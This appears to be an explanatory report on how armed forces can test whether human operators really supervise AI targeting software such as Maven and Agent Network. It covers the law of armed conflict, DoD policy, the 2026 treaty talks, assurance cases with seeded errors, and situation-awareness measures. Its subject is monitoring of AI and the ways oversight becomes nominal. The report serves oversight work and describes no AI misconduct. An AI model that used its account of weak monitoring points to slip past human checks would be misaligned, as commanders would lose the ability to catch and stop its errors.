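# Testing whether human operators can supervise military AI in targeting decisions

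## The human supervisor and the AI in the targeting cycle

Targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, when, and with what weapon. For most of the twentieth century, people did nearly all of this work. Analysts studied photographs and intercepted signals, staff officers compiled target lists, lawyers and weapons specialists reviewed them, and a commander gave the order. Software now does a growing share. It picks out vehicles in satellite images, combines these detections with other intelligence, ranks the potential targets and proposes ways to strike them. Some weapons also select their targets after launch.

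Armed forces that use this software usually promise that people supervise it, and US policy requires commanders and operators to keep judgment over the use of force. The operator runs the system and reviews its outputs, and the commander holds the authority for the attack. To supervise an AI, a person has to understand what the system is doing, judge whether its output is right, and have the time and means to change or stop it. Armed forces use test and evaluation (T&E) to find out whether a particular crew can do that with a particular screen and perhaps thirty seconds per target. T&E means collecting evidence about a system under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria.

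### The OODA loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the most widely used military model of decision-making in the early 1970s. Its four stages are observe, orient, decide and act. Observing is gathering information. Orienting is interpreting it using training, experience and existing beliefs. Deciding is choosing a course of action, and acting is carrying it out, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again. Boyd argued that a side that completes the cycle faster or better than its opponent acts on a situation the opponent has not yet understood.

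The loop separates failures that need different tests, which makes it useful to testers despite critics' complaint that it is vague enough for anyone to see in it what they like. For example, one operator never notices the ambulance parked beside the target. Another sees it but mistakes it for a military truck. A third recognises it but approves the strike anyway because of the software's high confidence score, and a fourth tries to cancel the strike when it is too late to recall the missile. The strike happens in all four cases, but a better display would help in only some of them.

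The targeting cycle rewards speed, but checking takes time. When software shortens the cycle by an hour, the total time saved does not show whether it removed an hour of copying coordinates between databases or an hour in which somebody would have spotted a mistake.

### One target, from detection to strike

The sequence below uses the example of a mobile rocket launcher parked at the edge of a village. It is simplified, and real staffs merge or reorder the steps when a target is about to move.

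In the observe stage, a drone photographs an area, and a computer-vision model scans the images, draws a box around one object and attaches a label and a confidence score. People chose where to send the drone, but the supervisor already relies partly on the model's output to know what is there. People may never look at the frames in which the model found nothing, so the supervisor tends not to see what it missed.

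Identification comes next. Software compares the detection with a radio intercept, last week's imagery and the known positions of enemy units. An analyst has to confirm that the object is a launcher, not a lorry carrying pipes, and that it belongs to the enemy. The software then ranks the launcher against other candidates, using priorities set by the commander. This ranking determines which targets get a careful look. People can reorder the list if they have a reason to doubt it.

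Staff then choose a weapon for the candidate target and review the proposed strike. Defense One (2026) describes this part of the US process as a chain of specialists: a "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes, planners turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the flying units. Software can propose which weapon to use on each target. It can also do much of the arithmetic in collateral-damage estimation, which predicts how much harm a given weapon at a given aim point would do to civilians and their property. For instance, it can draw a blast radius over a map of buildings, but somebody still has to ask whether the map is current and whether the houses are empty. The lawyer advises on whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive against the military advantage, and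 the commander makes that judgment. All of this is part of orienting, although it begins to overlap with the decision.

At the approval stage, the software presents the target, or a few options for striking it, and the commander accepts, rejects or asks for more. In the act stage, the order goes out, the weapon flies, and a human may be able to abort the strike until a point that depends on the weapon and the communications link. Afterwards, sensors capture new images, software compares them with those from before the strike, and an analyst judges what the strike did.

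The screen that shows the commander the launcher summarizes half a dozen earlier judgments, several of which no person made. US policy still requires humans to select every target, Defense One notes. In the same article, Admiral Charles Cooper of US Central Command credits AI with doing hours or days of planners' work in seconds. The two are compatible, but a log entry recording a human selection looks the same whether the person examined the evidence or only glanced at it, so the log alone cannot show whether anyone supervised.

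### In, on and out of the loop

The AI in the walk-through only made proposals, so it is a decision support system, meaning software that gathers, interprets or ranks information, or proposes actions, for a human who decides. An autonomous weapon is different in law and in engineering. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the current administration calls the Department of War, defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats that definition and also defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that should engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A guided missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, even if its seeker is highly sophisticated.

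A second set of terms describes the human's role. A human *in* the loop must approve or reject what the system recommends. A human *on* the loop monitors the system and steps in only when something goes wrong. When the human is *out* of the loop, the system runs without human oversight or intervention.

Maven Smart System, the main US software platform for targeting, keeps a human in the loop because somebody must approve its proposals before anything happens. The Patriot air-defence system in its automatic mode puts the crew on the loop. It can fire at tracks it has classified as incoming missiles, while the crew watches and is responsible for stopping it if the classification is wrong. Britain's ALARM missile, which the Royal Air Force retired in 2013, had a mode that left the human out of the loop. After launch it climbed, hung from a parachute and waited for an enemy radar to switch on,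 then attacked it. The aircrew had chosen the area and the type of target, but nobody approved the particular radar. ALARM could do this with little that anyone would now call AI. In the guidebook, DoD describes autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one means of performing it, and says that an autonomous system need not use machine learning.

The same system may fit all three of these labels at different times, depending on its design and the situation. DoD therefore says testers have to evaluate the system with and without human interaction, including when the design relies on a human to intervene and no one does. They also have to test the handovers, especially when a system that has been running alone needs a person to take over.

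The label "human in the loop" describes who has permission to do what, but not how good the supervision is. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations in May 2026 with representatives of Palantir, which makes Maven's software, that parts of the company's platform can run automatically to the point where a person approves the target and the system completes the link from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. A human is in that loop by any definition, but all of the supervision rests on one tap of a screen and on what the soldier knew before making it.

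### Maven and Agent Network

This question now matters most for Maven because of the system's reach. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Maven has no sensors or weapons of its own. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Al-Monitor (2026) that it is "essentially an overlay" that draws together sensor data, satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy troops and information on deployments. In a Pentagon demonstration that Al-Monitor describes, the software turns an observed threat into a targeting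 workflow by weighing which aircraft or other assets are available and presenting the commander with options. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before.

On June 25, 2026, the department announced a further step, Agent Network. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The project is the second of seven in the department's AI Acceleration Strategy. It builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from Lumbra,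 a smaller company. The regional commands for the Pacific, for Europe, and for Central and South America are partners in the project. MeriTalk lists its uses as operational planning, "predictive targeting" and decision-making workflows, all with human-supervised agents.

According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders stay in charge of every decision. If so, it is a decision support system with a human in the loop. But that promise covers the decide stage, and the agents work earlier. Suppose they read ten thousand reports overnight and present three options in the morning. The commander can refuse all three, but cannot object to the agents passing over a particular report, because that report never reached the screen. If predictive targeting means estimating where a target will be, the check is harder still, because there is not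 yet a photograph of the target in the predicted place. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, notes persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, though the value of that promise depends on what the testers test.

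### Testing the model and testing the team

Military testing has two traditional branches. Developmental testing accompanies design. It covers components, subsystems and the integration of hardware with software, and verifies that the product meets its technical specifications, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Operational testing examines tactics and operating concepts, using representative users, missions and adversaries. For an abort function, a developmental test might establish that the cancel command reaches the missile within half a second. An operational test would establish whether a tired crew with a dozen alerts on the screen and a jammed radio link notices that it should cancel. In its autonomy guidebook, DoD now wants the branches to overlap in one continuous programme, because software changes too often for a single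 sequence of tests ending in a final judgement.

AI adds a layer of testing below both, because testers can examine a model on stored data without an operator. The usual measures are accuracy (the share of all the model's classifications that are correct), precision (the share of the objects it flags that really are targets) and recall (the share of the real targets that it flags). These are easy to compute and compare, but they are of little use for judging whether an operator can supervise the model.

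Suppose, for example, that a model examines 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are rocket launchers. It flags 60 vehicles as launchers, and 45 of them are. It has therefore missed 5 launchers and wrongly flagged 15 other vehicles, so 980 of its 1,000 classifications are correct. Its accuracy is 98 per cent and its recall is 90 per cent, but its precision is only 75 per cent, so one in four of the vehicles it sends to the operator is not a launcher. If the operator catches 12 of the 15 mistakes, 3 wrong targets go forward, compared with 12 if the operator catches only 3. The model's accuracy, recall and precision are the same in both cases.

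Now suppose that engineers improve the model so that it still finds the same 45 launchers but wrongly flags only 5 vehicles. Accuracy rises to 99 per cent and precision to 90 per cent. If operators who rarely see mistakes stop looking for them and catch none, 5 wrong targets go forward, more than the 3 that got past an alert operator with the worse model. Operators may not behave this way. The arithmetic shows only that a better model can lead to a worse outcome, and that testing the model alone would not reveal this.

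DoD's autonomy guidebook supports testing an AI component as part of the whole system. It compares the component to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem and then continue to evaluate in the finished aircraft. Practice has lagged behind this guidance. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) observes that test and evaluation has concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected how it works with its operators, which may also affect performance. This may be changing. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked industry for a system to test whether teams of humans and AI achieve better mission outcomes than either alone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

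Outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone is a good standard for judging whether a human-AI team is useful, but a weak one for judging whether the human is supervising the AI. A team could meet it because the operator supplies fresh information from the field, even if the same operator approves every bad target the AI nominates. To test supervision, testers have to examine what the operator does when the AI is wrong.

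### Mapping the supervisor's task to the loop

In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published four frameworks for organising the test and evaluation of AI, covering the model, the human user, integration with other systems, and operational use. The human-systems framework, dated April 2024, maps 13 concepts onto the stages of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In announcing the set, CDAO (2024) said this framework emphasises factors including users' trust in the AI, cognitive load (the mental effort a task demands) and transparency.

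The detailed requirements came in December 2024, when DoD (2024) issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It obliges test agencies to evaluate "human-machine integration" and lists what that includes. DoD does not arrange the items by stage, but most of them fall into place along the loop without much forcing:

| Stage | What the supervisor has to do | What the 2024 manual has testers evaluate |
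|---|---|---|
| Observe | Notice what the system is doing, and that something is off | Usability of the interface; the user's ability to recognise unexpected behaviour |
| Orient | Understand the output and whether present conditions suit the system | How well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope |
| Decide | Accept the output or reject it | Confidence between user and system, including the user's ability to interpret its decisions |
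| Act | Change or stop the action in time | How fast the system responds to the user; the user's ability to react before an unintended outcome |

The entry for the decide stage is the weakest, because an operator can feel confident in a system that is wrong. Supervision depends on whether the operator's confidence rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. A questionnaire cannot establish this unless the answers are compared with a record of the system's right and wrong outputs.

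The April 2024 framework still appears to be current. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page linked to it in July 2026, and no successor is known. Its status has since become harder to confirm, because the office has been redesigning its website and has changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office, under a presidential order requiring federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Vincent found in November that the new site no longer named most of the office's leaders, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

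Later guidance supplements the framework but does not replace it. The September 2025 autonomy guidebook also uses the OODA loop, but applies it to the machine. It identifies the central difficulty as the lack of continuous human control, which means the system itself must observe, orient, decide and act in whatever conditions it meets. The two uses are easy to confuse. A tester following the guidebook checks whether a drone correctly perceived a vehicle, whereas testing supervision requires checking whether the operator knew what the drone had perceived. The guidebook does cover teams of humans and machines, but excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". On a plain reading, that rules out Maven and Agent Network, which produce options on a screen.

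Decision aids fall instead under a companion volume, DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which names human-systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the critical areas for developmental testing. The December 2024 manual covers operational testing and requires testers to examine the human and the machine together. As issued, it does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, though DoD intended to update it once test procedures for them had matured. DoD has not published the design of Agent Network's agents, but its references to "frontier AI companies" suggest that they run on large language models. If they do, the manual as issued does not cover them, which leaves a further gap in the test guidance for Agent Network.

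## What law and policy require, and how it becomes a testable claim

A test of supervision needs a standard to judge the crew against. The oldest standard is the law of armed conflict, which places its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever software they use. National policies and a proposed treaty add demands about how much of the decision must stay with a human, but neither they nor the law specifies how well a crew must perform to pass.

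### Legal duties in attack

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those planning an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. The United States has not ratified it, but DoD's law of war manual contains versions of the same duties.

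For the suspected rocket launcher at the edge of the village, distinction depends on whether the object is a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes, and proportionality on whether anyone is in the houses. Precaution may mean sending the drone back for another look, and calling off the strike if a family walks into the blast radius.

Whether conduct is lawful depends on the information available at the time, so strike results alone are a poor measure of supervision. A commander who checked carefully and still hit the wrong vehicle may have broken no rule. Approving a strike without checking may breach the duty to verify, even if the target turns out to be a genuine launcher.

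"Feasible" is hard to apply to AI-assisted targeting. A longer look may not be feasible if a commander has thirty seconds per target because the enemy is about to fire. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse when headquarters caused it by deciding to process a thousand targets a day, because the force created the shortage itself.

### Directive 3000.09

US policy also requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to leave commanders and operators with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which DoD first issued in 2012. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the January 2023 revision the first major update.

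DoD has never defined "appropriate". The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). A US government paper of August 2018 added that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. Commanders can exercise "judgment" without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets.

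Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) criticizes officials for repeatedly telling audiences that DoD policy always keeps a human in the loop, which it has never done. Defense One reports that humans must select every target in current US targeting, a stricter rule than the directive's. According to Lawfare, the directive bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra review before development. Senior officials must approve those weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent need.

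Semi-autonomous weapons generally avoid that review, so whether a weapon needs it can depend on what counts as a "specific target group" chosen by an operator. Tan gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the target group the commander selected.

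Other clauses give testers more to work with:

- The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", with clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.
- Testing must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
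- Operators and commanders must have training and doctrine that explain what the system can and cannot do.
- People must be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that shows unintended behaviour.

Even these are only partly specified. The directive does not specify how many operators must be able to understand an interface, or after how much training, so it is unclear whether nine in ten after a month would be enough, or half after a day.

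The directive is also due for an update. On June 5, 2026, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but as of early December there is no public sign of an update to the 2023 text. By law, the secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

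### Whether the directive covers decision support

The directive applies to weapon systems. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it appears to cover neither Maven nor Agent Network.

The directive could still be read to cover software that cues or ranks targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that cues targets to an operator or ranks them, and DoD normally counts the equipment that supports a weapon as part of the weapon system. This reading fits a ranking program built into an air-defence battery much better than the same program on a planner's screen, where it serves many weapons and is part of none. Tan finds it unclear where agents that propose courses of action would fall, and suggests that in future the autonomy may lie in a network of connected platforms instead of any one weapon. A policy that applies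 to individual weapons would then miss much of what needs supervising.

The duties in attack apply to any strike that decision support contributes to, and DoD's December 2024 manual requires operational testers to evaluate how humans and AI work together. The June memorandum also covers decision support, because it requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is close to a definition of supervision, but it doesn't specify how much monitoring is needed or how quickly problems must be corrected. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

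### Meaningful human control

Outside the United States, the more common phrase is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that dozens of states have expressed interest in a treaty based on it. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without such control or that target people, and would regulate the rest to keep them under human control.

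The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has turned the idea into more specific limits. In 2021 it recommended bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting the kind of target, the area and duration of operation, and the situations of use. It also proposed that a human be able to supervise these weapons, intervene and deactivate them. Testers need such specific limits to check whether control was "meaningful". For example, they can check whether a weapon stayed inside a ten-kilometre box for twenty minutes.

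Britain has moved closer to the American position. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* recounts that in 2011 its Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any real weapon would meet that description, so a promise not to build one ruled out little. Since 2022, British policy has instead required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean a person watching in real time or setting the weapon's limits beforehand.

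About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. It calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI generally, including decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover. But the blueprint is not binding, and each country decides what is appropriate.

### Disputes in 2026

In November 2026, states tried to turn one of these phrases into law under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that 128 countries have ratified and that takes decisions by consensus. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots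 counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

That support was not enough, because the decision had to be unanimous. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting in detail from the perspective of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

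States agreed to draw up rules by consensus by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that these could be legally binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal this year. An internationally agreed standard of human control is therefore unlikely before 2028, and each country will go on testing against its own.

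In the United States, the dispute has been over who may limit the military's use of AI. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it would not allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, and a legal battle followed. The June memorandum strongly favors the government. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz report in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely consider the contract clause a response to the Anthropic dispute. They also note that the memorandum makes the chain of command, not outside regulators,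 accountable for AI use.

In that dispute, Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is a claim about performance that can be tested. Whether a supplier should have a say in how armed forces use its product is a political question, but the memorandum's answer affects what evidence armed forces need. If they cannot rely on a supplier's restrictions as a safeguard, they have to show through their own testing that their people can supervise the system.

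The law already requires DoD to report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and to notify Congress when it waives the directive's senior review.

### How strict the requirement should be

Supporters of a binding rule object that a flexible one lets a force at war decide for itself what level of judgment is appropriate, at the time it most wants speed. If its enemy then skips a step, it has a reason to skip one too. A treaty would restrain both sides, and would give an officer under pressure a rule to cite instead of only professional unease. Supporters also argue that the law requires people to weigh the civilian harm from an attack, which they cannot do unless they can foresee roughly where, when and against what the weapon will strike.

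Wording is a problem for this position. Tan considers "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the American phrase, so a treaty that merely repeated it would settle little. Limits like the ICRC's would be clearer but hard to verify from outside, since a software update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons already fit several of DoD's definitions, depending on their operating mode.

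Supporters of flexible judgment argue that the standard should vary because weapons and settings differ. A ship's crew facing missiles over open sea has very little time and few civilians to worry about, while staff choosing a building to strike in a city may have days to decide and thousands of civilians nearby. A single approval rule for both could leave the crew too little time to save the ship or permit careless strikes in the city. This is a good reason to let the standard vary, but the appropriate level of judgment should still be written down for each weapon and mission. Otherwise, nobody can show afterwards that a crew fell short of it.

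Others object to mandatory approval itself. Suppose a ship's radar detects eight missiles 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 80 seconds. If one officer has to approve every interception, the officer has less than 10 seconds for each, because the interceptors also need time to reach the missiles. The officer could exercise almost no judgment in that time, and the delay could kill the crew. Jamming can also make approval impossible by cutting the link between a drone and its operator. In War on the Rocks, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive argues that the war in Ukraine showed that AI-enabled weapons are useful, and that they are needed when electronic warfare cuts off remotely piloted ones.

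The argument from speed is strong for missile defence and fairly strong for jammed drones, particularly against military vehicles far from civilians. It is much weaker for the planned strikes that Maven supports, where a few more minutes of checking will often do little harm. Even for the ship, it is only an argument against having the crew approve every shot. The crew still has to decide when to switch on the automatic mode and notice when to switch it off.

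### From a phrase to a test

Whichever position a government takes, its testers need a more precise claim than "the commander exercised judgment". They can develop one by writing an assurance case, which sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. Safety engineers also use assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants.

The first step is to narrow the claim. For the launcher, it might read, "When brigade commanders who have completed the standard course use this version of the software to plan strikes on vehicles, they exercise judgment over each target it proposes." The evidence would have to be reassessed for a new version, a shorter course or a different kind of target.

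The table below lists four parts of the claim that could each turn out to be false. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the operator rejects or corrects, and the false rejection rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the operator rejects. Testers can measure the catch rate with seeded errors, which are known mistakes they put into the AI's output. The thresholds in the table are invented examples.

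| Claim | Measure | Condition | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding:** the commander knows what the proposal rests on and where it may be wrong | Correct answers to questions about the target, the evidence and the software's limits | Normal workload, with no help from the developers | 90 per cent of the critical questions |
| **Catching errors:** the crew stops wrong proposals without stopping too many good ones | Catch rate and false rejection rate | Realistic seeded errors that the crew does not know are coming | Catch at least 90 per cent; wrongly reject at most 10 per cent |
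| **Time:** the crew can finish a proper check before it has to decide | Time available compared with time needed | The busiest rate of proposals expected in combat | Enough time for 95 per cent of proposals |
| **Power to stop:** a decision to cancel takes effect | Share of timely cancellation orders that stop the attack | Jammed links and a change of crew during the mission | 99 per cent of orders |

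Each claim is based on the rules. The clauses on interfaces and training require operators to understand the system, and the duty to verify targets requires them to catch its errors. They also need enough time, because a precautionary check cannot protect anyone if there is no time to make it. Finally, they must be able to stop the system, based on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack and the directive's deactivation requirement.

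Testers should also check whether the evidence for the four claims, taken together, supports the main claim. If each claim holds for 90 per cent of the strikes in a test, the crew may have properly supervised as many as 90 per cent of the strikes or as few as 60 per cent. The higher figure applies if the failures all fall on the same strikes, and the lower if no two failures fall on the same strike. The four averages can't distinguish these cases, so testers should, as far as possible, collect all the measures on the same strikes. They should also avoid combining results from different conditions, because a high catch rate at ten proposals an hour is not evidence of how a crew will perform at sixty.

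Even a crew that meets all four thresholds may judge badly, because proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage, and there is no agreed correct answer to check that judgment against. Testers can still find out whether commanders weigh the two at all. For example, they could show two groups of comparable commanders the same launcher, with the houses beside it empty in one version and twelve people inside them in the other. If both groups approve the strike equally often and give the same reasons, the commanders do not seem to have considered the civilians. That result would need an explanation, but it would not prove that approval was wrong, since the launcher might be about to fire on a crowded town.

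### Who chooses the threshold

Neither the law nor the directive contains the 90 per cent in the table, and no experiment could supply it. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and that testers compare two ways of reviewing them:

| | Quick review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70 per cent | 90 per cent |
| False rejection rate | 4 per cent | 20 per cent |
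| Wrong targets approved | 15 | 5 |
| Correct targets rejected | 38 | 190 |

Strict review prevents 10 wrong strikes and gives up 152 correct ones, or about 15 valid targets for each mistake avoided. Testers can measure that ratio and its uncertainty. Whether strict review is the better choice depends on what the wrong strikes would hit and what the missed targets would go on to do. Quick review may save more lives if the mistakes are mostly empty lorries and the missed targets are launchers firing on a city, but it is hard to defend if the mistakes are family homes and the valid targets are parked trucks. People can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the choice, because they give different weight to foreign civilians, their own soldiers and the success of the mission.

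Commanders and political leaders should choose the pass mark, because they answer for the use of force, with lawyers advising on what the law rules out. They should choose it and sign it before the test, since afterwards they can set it just below whatever the crew achieved. If they never choose one, the testers will end up doing it, perhaps by copying a figure from an earlier programme.

Requiring only that the new process be no worse than the old one still involves a value judgment, because it accepts the old error rate, which the force may never have measured. It also doesn't account for the number of strikes. If 5 per cent of approved strikes are wrong under both processes, a headquarters that goes from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 would meet this requirement even though its wrong strikes rise from 5 a day to 50.

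## Observing and orienting: measuring what the operator understands

The first claim in the launcher's assurance case was that the commander knows what a proposal is based on and where it may be wrong. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and they have argued for almost forty years about how to measure it, mostly in pilots, drivers, air traffic controllers and hospital staff. Their methods transfer fairly well to an operator who reviews targets on a screen, but the main difficulty is that the information on the screen may be wrong.

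### What a supervisor has to know

An analyst who looks for rocket launchers by hand has to know what the object is, who is in the houses beside it, and where friendly troops are. An operator who supervises software that looks for launchers has to know all of this and also keep track of the software's current state, such as which sensors it is using and how old their pictures are. The operator also needs a fair idea of what the software will do next, such as whether a second radio intercept would move the launcher up the list, and of the conditions that make it unreliable, such as snow or camouflage netting.

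Knowing the last two depends on the operator's mental model, which is their idea of how the software behaves. A wrong model can go unnoticed for months. For example, an operator might believe that the confidence score reflects all the intelligence on a target when it reflects only the image. That operator will perform well until the image and the other intelligence disagree.

Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most of the field uses, divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant facts, such as that the drone feed froze at 14:10. Level 2 is understanding what they mean for the task, in this case that every nomination since then rests on old pictures. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, such as that the software will go on proposing a strike on a vehicle that has probably left. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational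 Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends this model to military testers, partly because it lines up easily with the OODA loop.

Critics say that the three levels are too simple, and that "situation awareness" is only a label for several mental processes. They may be right, but a tester can avoid most of that dispute by checking whether the operator knows specific facts that the decision depends on.

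Experience helps with all three levels, but experts also see what they expect to see. Green and colleagues give the example of air traffic controllers who miss that an aircraft is not the type printed on their flight strip. A targeting officer who has approved two hundred correctly labelled launchers may similarly miss one that is labelled incorrectly.

### Freezing the scenario

The best-supported way to measure awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley published in 1988. It is a freeze probe, meaning that testers stop the scenario and ask questions:

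1. Testers interview experienced operators and list the goals of the job, the decisions it involves and the information each decision needs at each level. This is called a goal-directed task analysis, and it takes a lot of work.
2. They turn the list into questions. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be relevant and clear, should not ask for opinions, and should have answers that are plainly right or wrong.
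3. The operator works through a realistic scenario in a simulator, and the testers pause it at a random moment.
4. They blank the screens, so that the operator has to answer from memory.
5. The operator answers a few questions, and the scenario resumes.
6. Testers score each answer against a record of what was true at the moment of the freeze.

Suppose 12 operators each answer one question per level at each of six freezes, which gives 72 answers per level. If they get 65 right at level 1, 50 at level 2 and 30 at level 3, the scores are 90, 69 and 42 per cent. Reporting only the overall average of 67 per cent would obscure that these operators see nearly everything but can predict very little. If each question had four options, even the 42 per cent would overstate their ability to predict, because operators who knew the answer only 22 per cent of the time and guessed otherwise would reach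 the same score.

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools, and concluded that SAGAT is current best practice. In 152 studies where theory predicted a difference in awareness between two conditions, SAGAT detected it 85.5 per cent of the time. In the 64 studies that used the method as Endsley intended, the figure was 94 per cent. This is decent evidence that SAGAT measures awareness, although it assumes that the theory was right each time, and researchers may not have published their failures. There is much less evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results when repeated.

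The freeze is the obvious drawback, because testers cannot blank the screens of a headquarters running a live operation, and stopping an operational test makes it less realistic. Green and colleagues suggest adding separate trials of less than a day, in a simulator or with a few of the participants, where testers control the scenario and know the true situation throughout.

### Questions for an operator reviewing targets

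Salmon, Stanton and colleagues complained in *Situation Awareness Measurement* that few awareness measures were designed for command and control, so testers of targeting software will probably have to write their own questions. The examples below are for an operator with a queue of AI-nominated vehicles around the village.

| What it tests | Question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Situation, level 1 | How many people have entered the house nearest the launcher in the past ten minutes? | Scenario script |
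| Situation, level 2 | Which of the proposed aim points puts the clinic inside the blast radius? | True positions of the buildings |
| Situation, level 3 | If the commander approves the strike now, where will the bus be when the weapon arrives? | Scripted route |
| AI's present state | How old is the newest image behind the top-ranked nomination? | System log |
| AI's reasons | Which single source, if withdrawn, would take this vehicle off the list? | Rerun of the software without that source |
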